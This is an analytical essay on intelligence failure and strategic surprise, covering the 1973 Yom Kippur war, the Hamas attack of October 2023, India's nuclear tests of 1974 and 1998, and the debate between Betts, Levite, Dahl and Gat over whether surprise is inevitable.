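Kam's *Surprise Attack: The Victim's Perspective* (1988), which draws on eleven attacks between 1940 and 1973, is the fullest study of why people hold on to beliefs like the concept. Kam defines surprise as the result of a development that happens "contrary to our expectations", in words quoted in INSS's *Strategic Surprise*. The more of the victim's assumptions are wrong, the later and vaguer the warning will be, and the less prepared the victim will be when the attack comes.

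Kam starts with the individual analyst, who cannot take in everything that arrives and so relies on existing beliefs to decide what a report means. The report then seems to confirm the beliefs used to interpret it. Confidence in one's own strength makes this worse. Chorev, drawing on Kam, explains that leaders who are sure of their superiority also tend to be sure that the enemy is deterred. They take each quiet month as proof, although the enemy may be using the time to prepare.

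Colleagues could correct such errors, but members of a small, close-knit group often share the same belief and want to agree with each other. The leaders around Meir also had little else to compare with Zeira's estimate, because his research department was the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence for the whole country.

Rank and secrecy within an organisation can also keep warnings from being passed on or checked. On 1 and 3 October Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the southern command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be a cover for war. His superior did not pass his reports on to headquarters. Zeira also chose not to switch on some highly sensitive listening devices that might have settled the matter. He was confident of the answer, so he had little reason to risk a secret source to check it.

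Kam gives the most weight to individuals' mistakes and does not fully show how the different levels of analysis combine. In 1973 the organisation seems to have mattered at least as much as individual error. Plenty of officers disagreed with Zeira, but his assessment became the state's because no one else was responsible for producing one. Kam recommended a more open spirit in intelligence agencies and a lower alarm threshold. More openness would have helped Siman-Tov, but a lower threshold would have produced more alerts like the one in May, and more of the distrust that Kam warned about.

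Some of the delay had little to do with beliefs about Egypt. The CIA's analysts think Meir and her ministers hesitated to mobilise partly because it would look like provocation. Mobilising would also have meant admitting that the costly line along the canal had been a waste, since Israel had justified holding Sinai by saying that doing so removed the need to mobilise before an attack.

### Weapons the Israelis already knew

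Israeli intelligence knew that the Arabs had the two weapons that caused the most shock. The Sagger was a Soviet anti-tank missile that infantrymen could carry and steer by wire to a target up to 3,000 metres away. It had appeared in a Moscow parade in 1965, according to Israeli military sources in JTA's *Syria Has New Soviet-made Anti-tank Missile*. The SA-6 was a mobile anti-aircraft missile that Israeli aircraft had no electronic equipment to counter.

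The surprise came from how the Egyptians used these weapons. Infantry crossed first, in small boats, with Saggers for long range and simple RPG-7 rockets for short range. Sendak (1979), in *The Airborne Anti-Armor Defense*, gives an average of 55 infantry anti-tank weapons per kilometre of front. The Egyptians fired more Saggers from earth mounds on their own bank, and the Israelis had taken these mounds for observation posts. About 60 anti-aircraft missile units of different types and more than 2,000 guns stood behind these positions.

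In 1967 Israeli tanks charged Egyptian infantry without infantry support, and the Egyptians ran. On 6 October 1973 Israel had 293 tanks in Sinai, and about half were out of action within 36 hours. On 8 October an Israeli tank battalion drove into an ambush and lost nearly all its tanks. By 9 October Israel had sent about 700 tanks to the front, and only 300 were working.

The CIA's study found that tanks had hit at least 75 per cent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war and 90 per cent of the Arab ones, although many people decided afterwards that the missile had made the tank obsolete. Those figures cover both fronts and the whole war, so missiles may well have accounted for a larger share of the losses in Sinai in the first three days. But the study makes it hard to maintain that the Sagger missile alone stopped the Israeli army.

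The results in the air were stranger. Israel lost 51 aircraft on each front.

| Egyptian front | Aircraft lost per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| 7 October, the worst day | 2.86 |
| 6–9 October | 1.69 |
| 10–24 October | 0.29 |
| Whole war | 0.61 |

The air defences largely succeeded in their purpose of protecting the army below, even though the rate of Israeli aircraft losses for the whole war was less than half that of 1967, when Egypt had far fewer missiles. Israeli pilots had to fly high and dodge, so their bombing was inaccurate, and they could not circle over the battlefield looking for targets as they had in 1967. The Israeli army had relied on aircraft to make up for its shortage of artillery, so it now lacked enough air support as well.

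According to *Prediction and Intelligence*, the first chapter of a book by the Israeli officer Meir Finkel, Kam distinguished between surprise from weapons the victim does not know about and surprise from known weapons whose effect the victim has misjudged. The Sagger belongs to the second group. Kam put the Japanese torpedo used at Pearl Harbor in the first, although it was arguably a mixture of the two.

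Handel's *Technological Surprise in War* (1987) opens with a quotation about the gap between inventors, who do not know what soldiers want, and soldiers, who do not know what science could do for them. A similar gap probably contributed to the losses in Sinai. Intelligence officers knew the Sagger's range and tank commanders knew how they planned to attack, but someone had to combine the two to work out what would happen to a tank charge against hundreds of missiles. The Israelis had a French wire-guided missile that they could have used to find out.

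### Flexibility or prediction

Israeli tank crews learned to manage the danger from Sagger missiles within four or five days. A Sagger needed 20 to 30 seconds to reach its maximum range, and its operator had to steer it all the way. Crews therefore posted one tank to watch for launches, while the others took cover or fired at the launch point to spoil the operator's aim. They also went back to fighting alongside infantry.

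In *On Flexibility*, Finkel (2011) uses cases like this to argue that armies depend too much on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield, which he says generally does not work. The enemy changes his plans in response to one's own, and nobody can be sure how a weapon will perform until both sides are fighting. Finkel favors an army that recovers quickly, with varied forces and commanders used to improvising.

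The case supports him only in part. The tank crews' quick recovery owed a lot to good training. But Israel had trained its mechanised infantry for the tactics of 1967, and two divisions reached the canal without their artillery, so the army had to improvise without some of what it needed. The air force could operate freely over the canal again only after Israeli ground troops had overrun missile sites. A country also has to survive the first days of a war before it can adapt. Sinai gave Israel room to retreat, but the Golan was at most 25 kilometres deep. Flexibility can partly substitute for warning, but like warning it costs money in advance.

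More recent evidence comes from Ukraine. *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) compares what Western officials and analysts expected of four Russian weapons with what happened when Russia used them. Officials had described hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, as unstoppable. In May 2023, Ukraine shot down one of these missiles, a Kinzhal, using an American Patriot system and a type of interceptor from the late 1990s. It has since stopped about a quarter of the Kinzhals it has tried to intercept and, by the end of 2024, had reportedly stopped just over a third of the newer Tsirkons. In November 2024, Russia fired the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile of a class that hardly anyone had expected, at Dnipro. It caused alarm at first but reportedly did limited damage.

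Glide bombs did best, although they were the weapon analysts had thought least of. Russia fitted old bombs with wings and satellite guidance that let them glide about 70 kilometres. Ukraine has found almost no defence against them, and Russia ordered more than 70,000 of the kits for 2025.

Tracy's main finding is that surprise of either sort was short-lived. Once people had seen a weapon in use, they soon talked about it as ordinary. The same thing happened with the Sagger between the alarm of 1973 and the CIA's study two years later. Tracy concludes that forecasters should expect new weapons to fit into existing ways of fighting. That conclusion may be too reassuring, because he looks at four weapons in one war, leaves out small drones, and accepts that nuclear weapons did not become ordinary after use. He also measures mostly how people talk about weapons. Ukrainian soldiers may think of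 glide bombs as normal, but the bombs still helped Russia advance.

### The plan Israel held before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, about 4,000 fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza in about 30 places. They killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Wirtz (2024) applies Handel's risk paradox to the 2023 attack in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*.

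Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of Hamas's attack plan, under the codename "Jericho Wall", at least a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of it. Soldiers watching the border reported that fighters were studying the fence and practising how to breach it. Hamas sent its real messages by courier and over secure lines. On lines it knew Israel was tapping, it talked about not wanting another war. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could break through in a few places at most.

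Few of the officers who saw these reports thought they were false, but the officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's ability. This would have been true if the Israeli army had been alert, as they assumed, but their estimate was the reason it was not. Border units were at half strength for a Jewish holiday, and the army seems to have had no plan for an attack on this scale. In 1973 the general staff had similarly relied on getting a warning, which Zeira's confidence made less likely.

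*Bringing Politics Back In*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, disputes explanations limited to psychology and organisation. It attributes the surprise partly to the worldviews and priorities of Israel's political leaders, which affected whether they challenged, discounted or ignored the warnings they received. This is plausible, and Meir's hesitation in 1973 is consistent with it. But according to Wirtz, it is unclear whether any civilian official ever saw Jericho Wall, so ministers may not have had the chance to discount it.

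Having the plan did not prove that the attack was coming, because armed groups write plans that they never carry out. Nobody has published a count of the ambitious plans that Israeli analysts correctly dismissed. The risk paradox explains why people dismiss daring plans, but it does not show which ones are real. The training in July was better evidence, since Hamas was putting effort into this particular plan. It justified at least an exercise to test how a half-strength garrison would fare against Jericho Wall without warning.

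## India's nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Thar Desert, near Pokhran in Rajasthan. As Richelson (2006) shows in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, American agencies had studied India's nuclear programme since at least 1958. They knew that India could make a bomb, but they gave no warning of this test or of the next ones, at the same site in May 1998. The Israelis had plenty of good reports in 1973 but misread them, whereas the Americans who followed India had fewer reports and left some of the evidence unexamined.

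Roberta Wohlstetter published a study of the 1974 test in 1978. Her 1979 paper with Albert Wohlstetter and Gregory Jones dealt with the wider problem of civilian nuclear programmes. In both, she applied the theory from *Pearl Harbor* to the slow growth of a technology.

### Civilian work as noise

Plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a nuclear bomb, forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor is running. A chemical plant can then separate it from the used fuel. India decided in 1956 to produce and separate plutonium. Canada gave it a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the reactor's heavy water. By 1965 India had separated some plutonium, although it did not yet have a nuclear power station.

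The official purpose of India's plutonium separation plant was to fuel breeder reactors, which would produce more fuel than they used. India was decades away from having one, so Wohlstetter considered the plant a waste of scarce capital. But she did not think the plan began as a disguise for a bomb programme. The United States, Britain and Canada had similar hopes for breeders, and India was following their example. A country that wanted a bomb would separate plutonium, but so would many that wanted only electricity. By Bayes' rule, the plant was therefore very weak evidence of a bomb programme.

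Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, signals and noise mostly came in separate reports. In India, a single reactor, its plutonium and its trained engineers were evidence for both a peaceful program and a military one, so analysts could not separate the signals from the noise however carefully they read.

Intelligence agencies also could not have discovered a secret decision to build a bomb, because for years India made no such decision. Soon after China tested its first bomb in October 1964, India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, apparently allowed Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy commission, to shorten the time India would need to make a nuclear explosive, but he did not decide to make one. In April 1966 the CIA reported that India was doing limited research of this kind. Wohlstetter found the common phrase "keeping its options open" misleading for such a country, because India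 was steadily moving closer to a bomb. Once it was close enough, a minor event could lead it to decide to build one.

Uneconomic nuclear projects added to the noise, because when governments routinely pay for them, another one does not look suspicious. A strict cost-benefit test would have made India's plutonium stand out. Pakistan's case was easier to interpret. In the 1970s it was buying a plutonium separation plant from France although none of its reactors needed plutonium, and it offered to give up the plant if the nuclear powers destroyed their weapons.

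Even the explosion was ambiguous, because India described its 1974 test as "peaceful" and the United States had promoted the use of nuclear explosives for civil engineering under a programme called Plowshare. Canada rejected India's description and cut off nuclear cooperation. The US government had said since 1966 that a peaceful explosive was indistinguishable from a bomb, but it went on supplying fuel for an Indian power station. In 1976 the State Department argued that stopping the fuel would breach the United States' agreement.

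### When usable warning begins

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, but it has no police force. The most it can provide is a warning early enough for governments to act. Since the Wohlstetters and Jones counted warning time only from the point at which the military purpose is clear, let $R$ be the time the country still needs at that point to finish a bomb, and $D$ the time other governments need to agree on a response and carry it out. The warning is usable only if

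$$R > D$$

Civilian plutonium does harm both by delaying the moment when the military purpose becomes clear and by making $R$ smaller at that moment.

A country starting with nothing would need four or five years to build a simple reactor for making plutonium. It would then have to run the reactor, build a separation plant and extract the metal, for one or two bombs a year. Facilities built only for weapons would be fairly easy to recognise, so other countries would have years of warning. A country with a stock of separated plutonium has already done all this under a civilian label. It can develop the rest of the bomb separately, test it with ordinary explosives, and then insert the plutonium within days or even hours. The Americans assembled their first bomb in 1945 in 26 hours, including a break for sleep. In 1947 they kept their plutonium bombs in pieces, but nobody doubted that the United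 States was a nuclear power.

Estimates of the time India would need to make a nuclear device, once it decided to, show that $R$ was shrinking. Only the head of Canada's atomic energy board, who thought India was in no hurry, gave a long estimate.

| Date | Who gave the estimate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before early 1966 | Bhabha | 18 months |
| Spring 1966 | Some Indians | 6 months |
| March 1972 | Head of Canada's atomic energy board | 3–4 years |
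| March 1972 | Other officials at the board | At most a year |
| August 1972 | US intelligence agencies | A few days to a year |

Keeping the stocks small would not solve the problem, because a stock too small to make a bomb would be useless as a fuel reserve. The Wohlstetters and Jones calculated that, under the plans of the time, one spare load of plutonium fuel for each reactor would give Japan and West Germany more than 1,000 bombs' worth each in the 1990s, and Spain 650. They concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should hold no separated plutonium.

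West German officials objected that a country that really wants the bomb will get it anyway, so exporters may as well sell it the equipment and insist on inspections. India's history supports Wohlstetter's reply that few governments are so determined. Many more, she argued, are undecided or sincerely opposed to the bomb for now, and a stock of plutonium makes it easy for them to change their minds.

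Another objection is that a plutonium stock is a poor indicator that a country will build a bomb. Japan and West Germany both acquired plutonium and never built one, so treating every stock as a warning would produce mostly false alarms. But her proposal did not require anyone to predict which countries would build bombs. If no country without nuclear weapons may hold separated plutonium, inspectors who find some have found a violation, whatever the owner intends. The rule would turn an ambiguous activity into a signal while $R$ was still long. However, many countries with innocent plans would have to give them up, and India had fought since the 1950s against giving the IAEA such control.

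### What Washington heard from 1972 to 1974

The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) traces an unusually full declassified record through 23 documents. Around the start of 1972, several secret sources reported that India was about to test a device, and the reports were consistent enough for officials to take them seriously. On 14 January the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that India could easily test underground, for example in an abandoned mine. It added that the United States gave the subject only "relatively modest priority", so an Indian effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed".

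On 23 February, the bureau's director, Ray Cline, sent the CIA a longer assessment, *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test* (Cline, 1972). He accepted that India might already have built a device, but thought a decision to test was unlikely within a few months and might be years away.

The Canadians knew the programme best, and they disagreed among themselves. After talking to his Indian counterpart, Homi Sethna, the head of Canada's atomic energy board was sure that India would not test a device while Sethna and the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, held office. An American science attaché suspected that Sethna had misled him. Other Canadians mentioned that India had stopped releasing plutonium production figures about 18 months earlier. The halt was a better signal than the plutonium itself, since a purely civilian programme has less reason to hide its output. It had worried the Canadians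 enough that their prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

In June the State Department asked the Japanese embassy for its view. A diplomat there, Ryohei Murata, replied that India had decided to test, could do so at any time, and would use a site in the Thar Desert. He was right about the desert and nearly right about the decision, because Indian scientists had begun building the components a few weeks before. American officials discounted his answer after learning that it was not his foreign ministry's official view. This was a fair reason to doubt his claim about India's decision, but it did not justify ignoring the location, which satellites could photograph.

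In August the agencies produced a special estimate that put the chances of an Indian decision to test at "roughly even". The State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*, a study of what the government might do about a test, found no firm intelligence that Gandhi had given the go-ahead. It went to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, on 1 September and sat on his desk. The historian George Perkovich believes that Gandhi approved the final preparations that month.

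After that, Washington heard very little. In the spring of 1973 John Pinajian, who represented the US Atomic Energy Commission in India, tried to run an experiment at the country's main nuclear research centre. The Indian commission had approved it, but the centre's director, Raja Ramanna, who was one of the leaders of the secret test project, kept him out. Pinajian concluded that India "may well have decided" to test. The American consul in Bombay passed this on in April, calling it impressionistic but agreeing that the Indians did not want Pinajian to look around. When Pinajian got in a month later, he noticed that the staff responsible for experimental work were absent. The secretary of state, William Rogers, asked for more information, but the agencies did not revise their estimate.

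In January 1974, four months before the test, the US embassy in New Delhi lowered its estimate of the likelihood of a test. *India's Nuclear Intentions* (US Embassy India, 1974) reported that there had been virtually no rumours of a test in 1973. The embassy admitted that this was "no guide" to the government's plans and that it knew little about any internal debate. The silence was weak evidence. If the embassy had only a 10 per cent chance of hearing about a secret decision, hearing nothing should have reduced a 50 per cent estimate to about 47 per cent.

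The embassy relied more on India's economic troubles. In 1972 it had speculated that a severe crisis might tempt Indian leaders to seek a psychological lift from a nuclear explosion. By January 1974 India was short of food, fuel and money, and the embassy argued instead that people with such worries would care less about national prestige. On the day of the test it returned to its first theory, telling Washington that Gandhi had needed to offset the gloom at home. Both theories were plausible, so the state of the economy should not have moved the estimate much in either direction.

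### The post-mortem

The Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (July 1974) found that India had been a low priority and that analysis of its nuclear plans "fell off" in the 20 months before the test. Those months began in October 1972, just after Gandhi is thought to have given her approval. Each group of analysts assumed that the "other guy" was responsible for finding hard evidence of Indian intentions. Analysts requested and received satellite photographs but never asked the interpretation centre to examine them. They also spent more effort on what India could build than on what it intended to do.

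The review criticised the August 1972 estimate for "waffling" and argued that the estimate's own evidence justified odds of 60–40 in favour of a decision to test. This is its weakest complaint. No sensible official would have acted differently at 60 per cent than at 50, and moving from 50 to 60 takes evidence only one and a half times as likely if India had decided to test as if it had not. The reviewers also knew what had happened, and hindsight alone could account for a ten-point shift.

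The estimate that India had an even chance of becoming the next country to test a nuclear weapon was already a strong reason to examine the photographs and follow up Pinajian's report. The agencies did less work on the question after publishing that estimate than before. The review recommended giving a much higher priority to tracking the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a second review in 1976 found that the recommendations had had little effect, partly because intelligence managers still did not know how much policymakers cared about the issue.

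### The second surprise

In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a test at Pokhran. The United States protested, and India did not carry out the test. Best (1998) notes in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, that many observers credit the protest with stopping the test, but that it may also have shown the Indians what American satellites could see.

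In March 1998 a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 13 April a CIA paper on the new government suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. That spring Indian leaders told American officials that they planned nothing hasty and would first review the country's security policy. India conducted nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May.

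Clark (2021) describes how India hid its preparations. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn. They covered the shafts with netting and the cables with sand and plants. They used radio code words, such as "White House" for one of the shafts. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and claimed to be going to conferences.

CIA director George Tenet asked retired admiral David Jeremiah to find out what had gone wrong. In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), Tenet said, "We did not get it right. Period." Jeremiah put much of the blame on an assumption, shared by analysts and policymakers, that the BJP would behave like a Western party and drop a promise once it saw the harm that keeping it would likely do. The BJP's previous government had lasted 13 days, and Jeremiah thought this had made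 its leaders eager to move fast.

The analysts' doubts about the manifesto were partly reasonable. Every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option, and the new prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, had a reputation as a moderate. According to Richelson, India had also come close to testing several times and pulled back each time, which may have persuaded analysts that it would again. But in 1995 it pulled back under American pressure after satellites found the preparations. That was poor evidence of what a more determined government would do if it expected to escape detection.

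The private assurances deserved even less weight. A government would give them whether or not it was planning a secret test, so they were almost useless as evidence of India's plans. Some of the officials who gave them may not have known about the test. Pakistan had warned that India was preparing one, but Jeremiah told reporters that Pakistan had been saying so since about 1974.

Jeremiah also found that the agencies collected more than they could read, so a lot of material ended up "on the cutting room floor". One analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. Jeremiah's team of ten spent about five days on the same evidence and could piece together hints of a test, but they knew what to look for. Work at the range had gone on for years without an explosion, so it was hard to see beforehand that the activity of the last few days was unusual. Best adds that the agencies watched the site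 regularly but not constantly.

### Noise or inattention

American analysts were right about India's technical ability, so policymakers had strategic warning in both cases, but they had no notice of the decision to test or the date. In 1974 this was mainly because hardly anyone was looking. Between September 1972 and the test, there were too few reports to obscure a signal. The agencies had the name of the desert, an American scientist whom the Indians kept at a distance, and photographs that nobody had asked the interpreters to study. More collection and more reading would have been the right remedy, although Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor gives little reason to expect much from either.

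The photographs might still not have revealed the test. State Department analysts had warned that India could hide one in a mine. Censors removed the discussion of the photographs from the released post-mortem, so the public cannot tell whether the film showed anything.

Noise probably mattered more before 1972, when it made India seem unworthy of close attention. Wohlstetter pointed out that intelligence officers did not know whether to look for a broken agreement or for dangerous but legal work, and had little reason to think anyone would act on what they found. She called the surprise of 1974 more a failure to settle a policy than a failure of intelligence. This diagnosis suited her case for tighter export rules, which she was making at the time. But the secret post-mortem had already suggested something similar, that the agencies' lack of urgency "reflected the attitudes of the policymakers",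 and the study on Kissinger's desk supports both accounts.

The 1998 failure looks more like Pearl Harbor, in that the opponent was deceptive, routine activity hid the unusual, and the United States held a firm belief about what the other side would find sensible. Some signals were also missing. When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he answered "about equal". His evidence does not support a more precise division.

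Jeremiah doubted that a warning in 1998 would have stopped the tests. The 1995 warning probably did stop a test, but the American protest and press reports about the evidence gave the Indians a good idea of what to hide next time. The Wohlstetters and Jones had written in 1979 that some responses require a signal that a government can make public without too much risk to its sources. Jeremiah accepted that using intelligence can reveal what the agencies look for, since intelligence has no value if nobody uses it. But he thought that after such a disclosure the agencies should assume that the other side will conceal the old indicators, and start looking for new ones.

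## Whether surprise is inevitable

After India's nuclear test in 1974, a review of American intelligence recommended changes that had little effect, and in 1998 India surprised the same agencies with more tests at the same site. Israel held an inquiry into the surprise attack of 1973 and was surprised again in 2023. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures like these are inevitable and that no reorganisation can prevent them. His critics point to attacks that the defenders foresaw, above all at the battle of Midway in 1942, and think that better information is what allowed them to do so.

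### Betts's argument

Betts started from the fact that evidence is nearly always ambiguous. Analysts may have too little of it, or a lot that conflicts. According to an E-International Relations essay on his theory, analysts and leaders then fill the gaps with intuition, so their earlier beliefs largely determine what they conclude.

When evidence is ambiguous, careful analysts hedge, and leaders can then pick out the part of the estimate that suits their existing policy. In August 1972, American agencies put the chances that India would decide to test a nuclear device at roughly even, a fair estimate that did not oblige anyone to act.

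Reforms might reduce these problems, but Betts thought that reforms decay. They take time and money every day, while the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare, so officials let them lapse unless they see some practical benefit. Betts recalled that even when he was briefly a junior staff member of the National Security Council, he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. A reform that requires a president to read more is therefore unlikely to last.

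His final premise was that each of the usual remedies creates a new problem. Analysts could assume the worst, but this is expensive, and people who are told that every threat is serious stop reacting. Several agencies could argue their cases before the leader, but a leader who is not an expert cannot easily judge between experts, and bad arguments gain credibility along with good ones. An agency could appoint a devil's advocate, but colleagues soon learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree, and may then take sincere dissent less seriously too. Merging agencies produces a clearer answer but removes the rivals who might have spotted a mistake.

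Even sensible advice about which kind of intelligence to favour can help in one crisis and do harm in another. A US Senate committee found that leaders had misjudged the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly because they concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. Betts pointed out that the failure of October 1973 was largely the reverse, since officials had disregarded warning signs because analysts had concluded in finished reports that war was unlikely.

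After the 1973 war, reformers wanted Israel to have an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a central evaluation unit and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. Betts pointed out that the United States already had a counterpart to each of these, and its agencies had failed to foresee the same war. This is good evidence that the reforms would not have been enough, though they might still have helped Israel, which had more sources on Egypt and much more at stake.

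### Some failures and this failure

If Betts is right, some failures will always occur. It does not follow that nobody could have prevented a particular one. Suppose a country faces $n$ separate dangers over a generation, and its warning system misses each with probability $m$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{at least one failure})=1-(1-m)^n$$

With 50 dangers and a miss rate of 5 per cent, the expected number of disasters is 2.5, and the chance of at least one is about 92 per cent. A reform that halved the miss rate would cut the expected number to 1.25, but the chance of at least one would still be about 72 per cent. After the next disaster, many people would wrongly conclude that the reform had not worked.

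Betts accepted that small reforms can reduce error. He claimed only that the obstacles "will make some incidence of failure inevitable", and he advised tolerance for disaster. He held much the same view nearly thirty years later in *Enemies of Intelligence*, where he wrote that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *In Print*, 2007). According to Dujmovic's (2007) review of the book for the CIA's journal, Betts also proposed a modest reform, in which a non-specialist known for exceptional thinking would argue in every major estimate that things might be about to change sharply. This role is close to the devil's advocate that he had criticised in 1978, and analysts could learn to ignore it in the same way.

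Officials who call their own failure inevitable are therefore claiming more than Betts did. In 1973 Eli Zeira could have switched on his secret listening devices, and the superior who received Binyamin Siman-Tov's reports could have forwarded them. Nobody can be sure that either step would have prevented the surprise, but both were possible at the time.

### Surprise despite warning

In 1980 Betts published an article in *Political Science Quarterly* on why surprise attacks succeed even when the victim has been warned. He observed that most major wars since 1939 had begun with surprise attacks, although the victims usually had substantial evidence beforehand. He thought scholars focused too much on collecting intelligence and too little on how leaders respond to it. He also criticized them for relying on single cases and for treating surprise as all or nothing rather than as a matter of degree.

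One of his examples was the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Barton Whaley, who wrote a book on the attack, had listed 84 warnings available to Stalin, including reconnaissance flights, tips from spies and leaks from the Germans themselves. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many reports pointed the other way. But Stalin knew the German army was on the border, and took its presence partly as pressure for concessions and partly as a defence against him.

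Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, reduces Betts's position to two propositions: accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, and failures are inevitable anyway. Wirtz gives Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 as a later example. About eight days before it, Charles Allen, the senior American intelligence officer responsible for warning, wrote that Iraq would soon be able to occupy much of the country. He took satellite pictures of the build-up to the National Security Council, but the administration did nothing to prevent the invasion. American and Kuwaiti officials thought Iraq was bluffing to win a disputed oil field. A convincing bluff requires massed troops, as an invasion does, so the officials could not tell from the pictures alone which to expect.

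The claim that signals are *always* present is less secure. It has exceptions if it means signals strong enough to persuade a careful analyst at the time, and Betts himself seems to have recognised one. Dujmovic reports that in 2007 Betts considered the main intelligence failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to be "insufficient collection of unambiguous information". Betts's critics had been making a similar point about Pearl Harbor.

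### Midway and the case for better information

Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, compared Pearl Harbor with Midway, a success for American intelligence six months later. By the spring of 1942, American codebreakers could read enough of the Japanese navy's main code to learn where the next attack would fall and roughly when. American carriers waited near Midway and sank four Japanese carriers. The opponents and many of the intelligence officers were the same as in December 1941, and Levite concluded that better information had made the difference. If so, analysts and leaders who are caught by surprise are usually blamed for misreading evidence they never had.

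His method was an improvement because most earlier scholars had studied only failures, so they could not check whether the supposed causes of failure were absent, or at least weaker, when warnings succeeded.

Betts disputed the comparison in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). One difficulty is that the two cases differ in more than the information available. In June 1942 the United States was already at war, so Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, did not have to decide whether Japan would attack at all or worry about provoking it. Pearl Harbor had also just shown him what carriers could do, which would have made him more receptive to a warning about them.

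The evidence about Midway was not perfect either. The Japanese called the target "AF" in their messages. To find out what this meant, the Americans had Midway send an unencrypted report that its water plant had broken down, then intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water. Wirtz notes that if the Japanese had shifted their map grid by one square, AF would have been over Honolulu. The Japanese could also have been setting a trap. Nimitz had to trust his intelligence officers, and a more sceptical admiral could have found reasons to doubt them.

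Wirtz adds that good signals before a success do not prove that signals were absent before a failure. He is logically correct, but Levite's explanation still fits Pearl Harbor well, since none of the messages the Americans had read named the target. The explanation fits October 1973 much less well, because the Israelis already knew where and how Egypt would attack.

Erik Dahl, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, combined the two explanations in his 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. He examined attacks by terrorists as well as by armies, and asked why some succeed and others fail, according to Air University's review. He argued that prevention requires specific, tactical intelligence and leaders who are receptive to it. General warnings seldom lead to action. Another Air University review reports that he found both conditions missing at Pearl Harbor and present at Midway.

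According to his theory, Allen's fairly specific warning about Kuwait achieved so little because the administration was not receptive. But calling leaders receptive because they acted would be circular. A fair test would have to measure receptivity beforehand, for example by how leaders had responded to earlier warnings from the same analysts.

Dahl's evidence from terrorism may also make prevention before a war look easier than it is. Wirtz points out that a government risks little more than bad publicity and the exposure of a source if the police arrest the wrong people. A country that mobilises against the wrong threat, however, may bring on the war it fears. Specific intelligence is also rare. Before September 2001, for example, American officials did not know where or how al-Qaeda would attack.

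### Thirteen surprises out of thirteen

In *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (INSS, September 2024), the Israeli military historian Azar Gat claims that every twentieth-century attempt to start a war with a surprise attack achieved surprise. He lists thirteen, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Attempts at surprise *during* wars had mixed results, which he attributes to countries being more alert once they are fighting. This distinction weakens the comparison between Pearl Harbor and Midway, because only Pearl Harbor started a war.

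Part of Gat's explanation is that wars are rare. He quotes Zeira's fable of a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that predicts peace. After the blue parrot has been right for thousands of days, few people will listen to the red one. Betts told a similar story about a British Foreign Office official who retired in 1950 after 47 years. Every year people had come to him with predictions of war, and he had denied them all. "I was only wrong twice," he said. If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96 per cent of the time, but his hit rate, the share of wars he predicted, was zero.

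Gat considers the objection that attackers may postpone an attack when the defender seems ready. He replies that it is still astonishing that every attack that went ahead achieved surprise. But cancellations could produce just such a record. Let $s$ be the share of planned attacks that the defender fails to detect, and $c$ the probability that an attacker calls off a plan that the defender has detected. Suppose that undetected attacks always achieve surprise and detected ones never do. Among the attacks that take place, the share that achieve surprise is

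$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)(1-c)}$$

If defenders detect half of all planned attacks and attackers call off nine in ten of those detected, about 91 per cent of the attacks that go ahead will achieve surprise. Thirteen surprises in thirteen attacks would then occur by chance nearly 30 per cent of the time, even though the warning system had stopped almost half of the planned attacks.

Nobody knows the real value of $c$. Gat argues that historians know the century's wars too well to have missed failed attempts, but a cancelled attack is not a war and may leave only a plan in a closed archive. India's abandoned nuclear test of 1995 shows that governments sometimes stop when others detect their preparations. Russia, however, invaded Ukraine in 2022 after American officials had publicly announced the date. Gat treats that invasion as an exception to the earlier pattern.

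The twentieth century may also include an exception. On 3 December 1971 Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, hoping to repeat Israel's success of 1967. India expected a raid and had put its aircraft in shelters, so the bombs did little damage. Gat could answer that the war had already begun, since Indian troops were fighting in East Pakistan, but then the perfect record depends partly on how one dates the start of each war.

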